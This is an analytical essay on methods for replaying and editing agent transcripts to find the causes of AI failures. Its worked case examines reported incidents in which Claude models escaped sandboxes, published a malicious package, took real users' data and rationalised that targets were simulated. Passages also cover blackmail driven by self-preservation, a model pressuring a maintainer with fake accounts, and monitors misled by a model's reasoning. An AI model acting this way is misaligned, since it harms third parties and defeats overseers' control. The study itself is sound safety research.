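The step where a run visibly fails is often a poor place to edit and resume it. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people mark the earliest decisive mistake in 1,140 failed runs. That mistake came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed it. When Canale and Soulis required one model to always correct the last step, its gain fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

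At the chosen point, Shah's method can resample the agent's action, force a different one, replace a tool's result, edit the context or switch to another model. Moving text is also an edit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved identical wrong claims from the model's own thoughts into messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A researcher who copies a sentence from the agent's reasoning into a tool result therefore changes both its place and its apparent author.

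Researchers can edit activations at one token or throughout the continuation, but only a single-token edit tests a cause at one moment. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) link prompt edits to activations without sampling new text. They keep a response fixed, change the prompt, and measure how the probability of each next token changes. They then train a module to edit the residual stream under the original prompt so that the model gives the same probabilities as it does under the changed prompt, which helps locate the positions that matter. The method avoids sampling noise, but because the response is fixed, it can't show what the agent would have done next.

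### Edits the model could have written

Researchers often write their edits by hand. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared these handwritten edits with sentences the model generated itself. In their main scenario, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of reasoning from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, then cut each chain at every sentence and resumed it 100 times from each cut.

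The models often restated an idea after the researchers had removed it, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Plans were harder to remove and had larger effects. Deleting a plan only once would have understated its importance, because the model could have written it again.

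The group next inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had little effect on the final decision. These often read as out of place, and the model ignored them or quickly overrode them. Effects were much larger when the group selected sentences with the same meaning from those the model generated at that exact point. Some kinds of these sentences eliminated blackmail altogether.

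These results favour model-generated edits, but the comparison is not perfectly matched. The group chose sentences using an automatic measure of similar meaning, so the model's own sentences may have committed it more firmly to a new plan than the other edits did. The method also can't test a thought the model never produces.

A second experiment shows how a cause can still affect a run after it is removed. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, then moved the opening of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Similarly, if researchers remove the user's remark about tonight's release and resume the run just before the calendar agent's deletion, the remark may still affect the agent through the forty steps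 written under that deadline.

In a related method, Jia and Mu (2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*) corrupt one step of a model's reasoning, discard everything after it, and let the model continue. How far the error spread depended on task difficulty, and it spread less in a model trained specifically to reason. If corrupting a step changes nothing, the model may therefore have noticed and corrected the error rather than ignored the step.

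### From the next action to the whole run

An edit that changes the next action may have no effect on the result of the run, or a much larger one. One reason is that resumed runs soon leave the recorded path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resumed run has a 2% chance at each step of taking a different action from the recorded one. The share that still matches the record after 50 steps is

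$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

Agent runs can be much longer than this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports averages of 28 and 33 steps on two benchmarks of coding and terminal tasks, with some runs reaching 200. At 200 steps, fewer than 2% of the invented runs would still match.

A different action need not be a worse one. Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings, provides a worst-case estimate of the damage. Suppose the program errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations the expert reached, and each bad step costs at most 1. A first error at step $t$ can spoil that step and all later ones, so over $T$ steps the expected extra cost is at most

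$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit is about 1.3 for 50 steps and 5.1 for 100. Doubling the length roughly quadruples it.

This limit, which grows with the square of the run's length, assumes that the program never recovers from an error. If the program instead gets back on course within $k$ steps of an error, the limit is $k\varepsilon T$, which grows only in proportion to the length. Both limits use an error rate measured only in situations the expert encountered, so the program's behavior elsewhere is unknown. Replay studies have the same gap when they measure how often a model agrees with the record one step at a time, because that rate doesn't cover the situations the model reaches after it first departs from the record.

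Environments often help agents recover. If the calendar agent edits the wrong file, the test still fails, so the agent looks again. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 20% chance of returning at each step. In the long run, it is off course for $0.02/(0.02+0.20)$, or about 9%, of its steps. If it could never return, 64% of runs would be off course after 50 steps.

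Correcting a robot model's written reasoning can improve its results or barely affect them. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) corrected the reasoning of two models as they worked in simulation. In a driving model, the share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions fell by 30.4% on a difficult subset of drives. In a model controlling a robot arm, the share of correct statements about what to do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%, but the success rate over 1,509 tasks hardly changed.

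*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), which Karnik and colleagues say studied the same arm-controlling model, found a large effect on whole tasks. Corrupted instructions cut success from 97.3% to 11.5%, and supplying correct reasoning raised it to 59.3%. The reasoning may have mattered more there because the robot had no other reliable statement of its goal. An edit's effect can therefore depend on what other information the agent has, so a replay should preserve that information too.

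### CHIVE

*Would this change your answer?*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, automates edit experiments with a system called CHIVE. CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chats, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes/no question to detect the behaviour, and the question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.

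Next, the investigating model proposes explanations and tests each one by editing the prompt and sampling 30 new responses. It runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments for each behaviour in the evaluation data. Another model answers the fixed question for every response, and a judge scores how well the experiments support the final explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short function that generates random numbers. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. The function's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

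With 30 responses on each side, chance alone can move the difference between two rates near 50% by about 25 points in either direction. The group therefore counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. These limits make the labels reliable, but they exclude effects between 15 and 50 points, and the 30% minimum excludes rare misconduct.

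The group used the results to test three tools that read activations: natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of the tools up to five times.

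None of the tools measurably improved the predictions. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across the settings tested, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools sometimes gave useful hints, such as that Gemma was thinking of a number between "min" and "max", but at other times missed the cause or misled the predictor.

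This is good evidence against inferring the cause of a behaviour from a description of activations alone. It does not show that activations lack causal information, since better tools might extract it. The group also excluded steering and patching, because using them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The study therefore did not test mechanistic claims that rest on such interventions. CHIVE's own experiments do not establish a mechanism either. Renaming the inputs showed that the names mattered, but not which part of the network responded to them.

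A blog post on *Would this change your answer?* notes that developers often use these tools to say what a model believed, and that the experiment did not test this use. Such statements can imply a causal claim. If a tool suggests that an agent thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction, that is reassuring only if the agent would have respected the restriction without that belief. The post recommends testing such claims with interventions where possible, and treating them as suggestive until they are tested.

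*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study, includes a commentary in which one of the researchers argues that the tools are most promising where behavioural tests are hardest. An example is a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, since it is hard to build a realistic scenario in which the model could cause serious harm. That may be true, but researchers are also least able to check a tool in such cases, and its failure in easier ones is a reason for caution. CHIVE also studied single responses of up to 500 tokens, and only about 9% of its main prompts came from agent or tool-use data, so its results may not hold for long runs.

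### Influential steps in scripted and live traces

Testing every step of a long run requires many replays. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, tried to predict which steps would matter before replaying any. One simple predictor was a step's centrality, meaning how well connected it is in the network of messages between agents. They also trained a predictor that combined centrality with other features, such as tool use and signs of uncertainty.

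Across 37 groups of traces, most of them scripted from existing datasets, centrality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the measured effects. On six groups written by a live model, centrality averaged 0.29 and the trained predictor 0.55. On live traces for science questions, centrality scored 0.06 and the predictor 0.51. The overall and live averages are not strictly comparable because Cha and colleagues calculated them differently, but a shortcut such as centrality that works on scripted traces may not work on traces an agent wrote itself.

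"Live" here describes only how the model produced the traces. Cha and colleagues still measured each step's effect by removing it and replaying the rest deterministically. Their result helps researchers choose where to cut, but it doesn't show that an effect found in replay would appear in a live run.

### Designing an edit experiment

Suppose researchers think the calendar agent deleted the test because the user said the release was due tonight. Before seeing any results, they should write down the claim, the edit and a fixed question for judging each continuation. They should also decide whether to keep the agent's turns between the remark and the deletion or let the agent redo them. Keeping them tests whether the remark still mattered at the moment of deletion, while redoing them tests the remark's effect on the whole run.

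If the researchers keep the later turns, they restore the code as it stood just before the deletion and check that unedited resumptions behave like live runs. They also need a placebo edit, such as removing an unrelated remark of similar length, because any change to the prompt may alter the agent's behaviour. They should confirm that the edit does what they intended, since in the web-agent study removing the chosen option often failed to produce the error. If an edit adds text to the agent's own turns, the agent should generate that text. The researchers can write edits to instructions themselves, as Anthropic did with the scope reminders and changes in realism in its incident analysis.

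The table gives invented results for 400 resumptions of each kind, all from the same point.

| Resumptions | Deletes the test at the next action | Test missing at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 40% | 46% |
| Unrelated remark removed | 38% | 47% |
| Deadline remark removed | 14% | 43% |

Removing the deadline cut immediate deletions by 26 points, with a margin of error of about 6, while the placebo made little difference. This supports the claim that the deadline made immediate deletion more likely. By the end of the run, the difference in deletions was only 3 points, with a margin of about 7, so many agents that first tried to repair the function must have deleted the test later. There is therefore little reason to expect that removing deadlines would keep agents from deleting the test.

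Detecting small effects takes many samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a behavior's rate from 50% to 40%, researchers need nearly 400 resumptions with the edit and as many without it. For a claim about the agent in general, 400 resumptions spread over 40 prefixes are more useful than 400 from one. With several prefixes, researchers should base the margin of error on the variation between them, because ten continuations of the same prefix share whatever was unusual about it.

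## A worked case: Anthropic's replay of incidents in which Claude reached real systems

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic later analysed the recordings with most of the methods that replay studies use, and published the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The case is useful here because the models' live behaviour is already known, so the remaining question is how well the replays explain why it happened.

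### What the models did

All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released versions, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

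Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, for its fictional target to install. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. After an internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule, the model searched for it, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped when it recognised a real company. In four runs of another exercise, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name and took its users' data.

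The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which made its own target unreachable and later broke into a third party's machine. It tried eight times during the run to end the task. Anthropic has studied this incident only briefly, so most of the experiments concern the other three.

After finding these cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The search doesn't give a useful rate of such incidents, because it deliberately included many runs unrelated to cybersecurity.

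### How the July reading changed

Anthropic first described three of the incidents on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The report relied on what the models had written. Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if PyPI were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed 2026. Anthropic took this as a sincere false belief, and an arguably reasonable one given the prompt. It was also somewhat encouraged by the internal research model's decision to stop.

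By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September report, still gave the older explanation that the environment had misinformed the model "and the model believed it". The article argues that the main weakness was in how companies run evaluations. That may explain how the models reached the internet, and Anthropic agrees that isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. But if a model believed it was in a simulation because of its drive to finish the task, correcting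 one false statement in a prompt might only lead it to find another excuse.

### The same evidence in and out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly made that judgement at only three points, about 1% of actions. It described the output as part of the simulation at 72% of actions and took no position at 27%.

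The comparison is uneven because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the output was real, but nobody asked the original model. The original model's silence explains little of the gap, though, because when it did take a position, it chose "real" less than 2% of the time.

The context also gave the model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. Suppose the prompt justified 95% confidence that there was no internet access, and each realistic output was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One such output would raise the probability of the real internet only from 5% to 17%. Three independent ones would raise it to 77%:

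$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4^3 \approx 3.4, \qquad \frac{3.4}{1+3.4} \approx 0.77.$$

On those assumptions, hundreds of outputs should have outweighed the prompt's claim. However, the outputs were not independent, because one elaborate simulation would make them all look real. According to the July report, cybersecurity exercises commonly include realistic details. The gap between 79% and 1% therefore shows how strongly the context affected the model's reading, but not all of that effect is necessarily bias.

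The internal research model offers a better-matched comparison, because it spent about 50,000 tokens debating whether its internet was real. Fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the model's original reasoning. The wrong conclusion was not a chance result, because the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of Anthropic's reruns of the debate.

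### Asking the model partway through

Anthropic also cut the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. By action 250 of about 1,880, the figure was roughly 15%, and after the first context compaction it fell almost to zero. It was still near zero when the model published the package, then jumped to about 40% after the second compaction.

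The weights did not change at that point, so the answers must have changed because of the new summary or the loss of the longer history. Someone who replayed the whole transcript as a single context would have missed this. It is also hard to say what Mythos 5 "believed" over the whole run, because its answers depended on what the scaffold had left in its context.

Mythos 5's answers about possible harm also depended on factors that had little to do with the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% of answers that it was told were private notes operators would not read. When it conceded a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in 7%.

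These answers come from the model from the original run, with its own history, which removes one common source of error. But no human spoke during that run, so every question put the model in a situation that had not occurred live. Anthropic also found that "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from a direct question about the internet. The results are stronger evidence that the model's statements were unstable than that any particular statement was sincere.

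### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5 acted because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it less likely to act. Anthropic tested this by resampling five turns from action 58, when the model was exploring its surroundings, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to uploading the package. Before resuming from each point, the researchers edited or added a turn to make the tool output look more real or more fake.

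At action 67, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of resumptions, and evidence of a real system raised that share to about 88%. The evidence barely changed what the model did. In every condition, it acted outside its sandbox (the closed test environment) in about 45% of resumptions from action 67 and 74–89% of those from action 58. In one resumption, the model wrote that the package index looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

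This is the assessment's best evidence against the July reading. The edit clearly affected the model, because its reasoning changed, and the unedited resumptions show what it would have done without the edit. But the model could note that a target might be real without accepting that an action would do harm. After these resumptions, pooled over both points, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in only 17% of answers, compared with 10% without an edit and 3% with fake evidence. The error bars were wide.

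An explicit statement that the host was real deterred Mythos 5, although ambiguous signs did not. When one line of tool output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of resumptions it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

### Reminders about scope

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of resumptions. The rate fell to 55% with one turn of activity after the reminder, 45% with two and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

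The 40% figure may not apply to live use, because the three turns after the reminder came from the original run, which contained no reminder. In the edited history, the model therefore receives an instruction and keeps breaking it. In a live run, the model would have stopped at once nine times out of ten, so few runs would reach that state. The experiment shows that a history of ignoring an instruction makes further violations more likely, but not how quickly an instruction becomes less effective while the model is obeying it. An operator who puts the scope in the opening prompt would want to know the second. Researchers could measure it by letting the model write its own turns after the reminder.

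### The decision to stop

The internal research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging event in the July report. When Anthropic resumed the run from the point where the model recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of resumptions. The report's suggestion that newer models respond more appropriately had therefore rested on a rare outcome, and a reader could not have known from the live transcript that it was rare.

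A low rate over ten turns need not mean that the model would have continued for long. If each stretch of ten turns gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 turns would be

$$1 - 0.945^{10} \approx 43\%,$$

and within 400 turns about 90%. If the model's decisions are correlated, so that a resumption which doesn't stop early is unlikely to stop later, it might go on indefinitely. Anthropic raises both possibilities and says it doesn't know which is more likely. Resumptions of 100 turns would help to decide, although errors in the simulated tools would have longer to build up.

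Changing the real company's name to a fictitious one cut the stopping rate to 0%, so the decision depended on evidence of a real target. Anthropic also wrote openings for the model's reasoning. The model stopped every time when the opening said the situation was real, and never when it said the situation was simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate to 14%, which is the right baseline for these two results, though it makes little difference when they are 100% and 0%.

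Anthropic added an instruction that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every resumption with this instruction, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target.

### A different cause in Opus 4.7

Resampling suggested a different explanation for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic asked during the attack whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it also said it was authorised to access the system. When asked who had given that permission, it always conceded it had none.

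The researchers resumed the run after adding evidence about whether the system was real or whether Opus 4.7 had permission to use it. Without an edit, Opus 4.7 touched the real system in about 69% of resumptions. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate, to about 67%. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firm message from the operator reduced it to zero.

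The percentages are consistent with 48 resumptions per condition. A sample of that size could miss a true change of 15 points or more, so the similarity between 69% and 67% doesn't establish that the registration record had no effect. The fall to 23% is far outside that margin. Anthropic therefore has good evidence that explicit prohibitions mattered at this point in the run, but weaker evidence that realism did not.

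### Testing monitors on the recordings

Anthropic also asked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, a language model that reviews runs after they finish, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and kept only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's claims about a simulation had evidently led the monitor to treat the actions as simulated too.

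This result should carry over fairly directly to live use, because the monitor only reads a finished record and would have received the same text after the live run.

A monitor that blocks actions is different, because its first block changes the rest of the run. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent act without asking the user each time, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's recorded actions. To see what the models would do next, Anthropic resumed some runs from the point of the block. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone. Anthropic expects that the classifier would have contained Mythos 5, but did not test how often the model might have got around it. The classifier would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions.

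### Signs of doubt in the activations

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 did not write down. One was the template lens, or T-lens. For each word $w$, it takes the average activation at positions just before that word in a body of text,

$$t_w = \mathbb{E}[\,h \mid \text{the next word is } w\,],$$

and measures how closely an activation from the run resembles this template. The researchers looked for templates of hedging words such as "probably" and "perhaps". In sentences that described the environment as simulated, Anthropic found raised scores at 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in a matched control. The model had written no hedges there.

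The 11.6% figure is 3.4 percentage points above the control, so about 70% of the raised positions are what the control would lead one to expect. The lens also can't show what any doubt was about. A model may be unsure whether a command will work while it calls its surroundings simulated. It may also be close to writing "probably" just because the word would fit the sentence. Neighbouring positions are far from independent, and Anthropic gives no margin of error for the difference.

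The other tool was an NLA, which describes an activation in words and can produce false details. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, the NLA description suggested that something was real. Anthropic counted a description only if the nearby text had no word such as "real" that the NLA could have copied.

The assessment gives no matching control for this figure, such as the same NLA applied to a fully simulated run that the model had no reason to think was real. Without one, it is hard to rule out that rare errors added up over many descriptions.

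The word "real" is ambiguous as well. In one example, the NLA's description was that the agent had confirmed that a real payment page had loaded. This could mean that the page belonged to an actual company, or only that a working page had loaded instead of an error. The word may also have come from the NLA itself, since the NLA is built from copies of the model and most payment pages in the model's training text are real.

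Anthropic also used NLAs on the models' answers to questions. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the descriptions referred repeatedly to rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted only if at least ten tokens had such descriptions in at least three of five NLA samples. Anthropic points out that this may be benign, because the model was writing an argument that it could continue and the NLA may simply have described that text.

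For the internal research model, the same test found rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but went on with the task. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Those answers are the right kind of control, but the sample may have been small, because only 15 answers to the main question were outside the 210. If the true rate were the same in both groups, a sample of 15 would contain no signal nearly half the time.

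Anthropic calls the white-box evidence inconclusive on its own and weakly suggestive, which seems right. It gives the evidence some weight because the two tools and the model's inconsistent answers support the same conclusion. That agreement would count for more if the tools had different weaknesses, but both may respond to words that would be natural at that point in the text. The activations alone do not justify reversing the July reading, and most of the evidence for doing so comes from the edited resumptions.

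### Other models in the same transcripts

To see what newer models might have done, Anthropic had them continue the recorded runs for one turn from just before a harmful step. The table shows approximately how often each model declined to proceed, as read from Anthropic's chart.

| Model continuing the run | Mythos 5's run | Internal research model's run | Opus 4.7's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the run | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
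| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 49% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |
| Opus 4.6 | 53–67% | 85% | 20–41% |

Mythos 5.1 did consistently well, but the comparison favours every model over the one that produced the run. Anthropic chose these points because the original model took a harmful step there. It did not select for harmful steps by the other models, which also continue a history they didn't write and may depart from it for reasons unrelated to harm. Even the older Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos 5 on Mythos 5's own run. A fairer test would also have Mythos 5 continue runs in which Mythos 5.1 did something harmful.

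The same problem affects answers about the transcripts. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted nearly every time that the reasoning in them was biased, while Mythos 5 did so for its own run only about 23% of the time. A model may admit another model's bias more readily than its own. Anthropic gives both warnings itself and says a proper assessment would run the newer models from the beginning in a similar environment.

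### Re-enactments in a simulated internet

Anthropic then built such environments. In the main re-enactment, a model attempted a capture-the-flag task whose only solution was outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet run by another model. In sets of 150 runs, Anthropic counted severely harmful actions, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

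The two newer models clearly improved on Mythos 5 but did no better than some older models. The rates were 21% for Opus 4.6, 22% for Opus 4.7, and 12% for Sonnet 5, which was the lowest. Anthropic advises against detailed rankings because the results depend on how the simulating model behaves. That model also tries to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

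Every harmful run involved a claim that something was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted the infrastructure as real but called the people bots or actors. Such claims were false in the original incident but are true in the re-enactment. A model that attacks a simulated company after correctly recognising the simulation may have the fault behind the incident, or it may only treat fictional targets differently from real ones.

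It helps to separate two quantities. Let $f$ be the share of runs in which a model decides that its situation is fake, and $r$ the share of those runs in which it then does serious harm. Since all the harmful runs involved such a decision,

$$P(\text{harm}) = f \times r.$$

If $f$ were 0.90 and $r$ were 0.91, their product would match Mythos 5's 82%. In live use, $f$ is the rate at which the model makes this judgement wrongly. If that rate were 1% and $r$ stayed the same, the model would do harm in 0.9% of comparable runs. A re-enactment can estimate $r$ if the model acts the same way whether or not its conclusion is justified, but it provides little evidence about $f$ in live use. Anthropic reports that newer models reached the conclusion less often and did less harm when they reached it. Both factors therefore seem to have fallen within the simulation.

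Anthropic ran two other kinds of re-enactment. In coding tasks outside cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this, although Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in its chart, at 70%. In a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face, no released Claude model attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs, which shows that the simulation could elicit an attack from a model disposed to it.

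The researchers also used re-enactments to look for a cause in training. Starting from one checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's training, they trained a version with more exercises that reward stopping at legitimate limits. A model grader scored its biased reasoning at 2.8 out of 10 on average, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Because the versions shared a checkpoint and faced the same scenarios, comparing them gives firmer evidence than comparing released models, though it still measures behaviour in a simulation.

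### A second investigation of the same model

In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately enabled internet access, Mythos 5 also submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this incident differently. They had the scaffold replace the transcript with a summary just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Adding a new fact to a summary avoids one problem with adding it to a full transcript, where hundreds of earlier turns would not reflect it. But the edited summary still describes an attack in progress, so the model starts with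 the plan already in its context.

The group added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once about four had been added, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time, when asked, that attacking would do harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, including those with all 16. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

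AISI's result agrees with Anthropic's finding that evidence changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did, and it comes from a different team, a different incident and longer continuations. It also suggests a limit to Anthropic's finding that a flat statement worked. That statement was in the latest tool output, whereas AISI's warnings were in a long summary, and Anthropic's own reminders lost much of their effect after a few turns.

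Järviniemi and colleagues found the gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they tested, not only in Mythos 5, although for some models it depended on how they phrased the question. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often. Opus 5.5 did not attack, but they think this may be partly because it was aware that someone was testing its alignment. They recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models have also said this when they were not in one.

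AISI's original runs provide a live count, which Anthropic's incidents lack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. Anthropic's re-enactment, which drew partly on this incident, produced severe harm in 82% of runs. The tasks and definitions differ, so the gap doesn't measure the re-enactment's error, but it is a good reason not to read 82% as a forecast.

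### How the assessment fares on each check

The table compares Anthropic's September assessment with the checks a replay study should pass. If the published report doesn't mention a check, Anthropic may have done it but chosen not to publish it.

| Check | Met | Not met or not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the state | Original models and transcripts, with compactions marked | No comparison of tokens, log-probabilities or activations with the live runs |
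| Authorship | Main experiments continue each model's own history | Some edits leave turns the model would rarely have written; no test of whether models noticed edits |
| Matching behaviour | Unedited resumptions serve as baselines | No live rate to compare them with |
| Meaning of measurements | Matched control for the T-lens; repeated NLA samples for answers | No control for the 44 of 234 actions; no validation of either tool on long cyber runs |
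| Causes | Edits towards both "real" and "fake"; a neutral opening in one experiment | Short continuations, with tools simulated by a model |
| Live confirmation | None | No test of a remedy in live runs |

The missing check on the rebuilt state matters more for some results than others. A small rounding difference or a lost formatting marker is very unlikely to explain a change from 90% to 40%, but it could affect a 3.4-point difference in T-lens scores. If the replay left out hidden reasoning or used context from the wrong side of a compaction, even the behavioural results would be in doubt. It would help if Anthropic reported how well the replayed model predicted the tokens of the live runs.

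The lack of a live rate is harder to fix. Mythos 5 and the internal research model each produced one incident run. Opus 4.7 produced four runs that attacked the same company, but Anthropic selected those runs because of the attacks. Knowing how many times that exercise ran with the same open connection would let researchers check whether resuming runs from its early stages gives a realistic rate. Anthropic could not responsibly confirm its findings by letting the models attack real systems again, but it could test harmless predictions live, such as whether a recent scope reminder stops an agent from editing files it has been told to leave alone.

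Anthropic acknowledges many of these limits. Its edits and simulated tools can't fully reproduce the original environments, and a resumed model may misbehave partly because its history already contains misbehaviour. Language models graded most of the outputs, and the researchers could not check them all, so they trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. For example, when resumed at action 67, Mythos 5 went outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs in one experiment and proceeded with the harmful step in about 77% in another. The two experiments differed in length and in what the graders counted.

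Anthropic is less convincing when it says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most because researchers have the most experience with them. Written reasoning misled it in July, and its later experiments show that Mythos 5's answers changed with privacy, phrasing and compaction. Written reasoning is good evidence of which considerations the model raised, but the edited resumptions deserve more weight as evidence of what drove its actions.

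Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine Anthropic's interpretation of the text. They can't repeat the work on activations because the model's weights are not public.

### METR's investigation

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. According to Anthropic, the agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of its own incident. METR appears to have published no findings from this investigation by early December 2026.

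Two other METR reports on Anthropic came out in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, without the access that the new agreement provides. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could say so and share its main conclusions about risk. If the incident investigation has similar terms, readers may learn whether METR agrees with Anthropic without seeing all the evidence behind METR's judgment.

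## Confirming a finding in live runs and wording the claim

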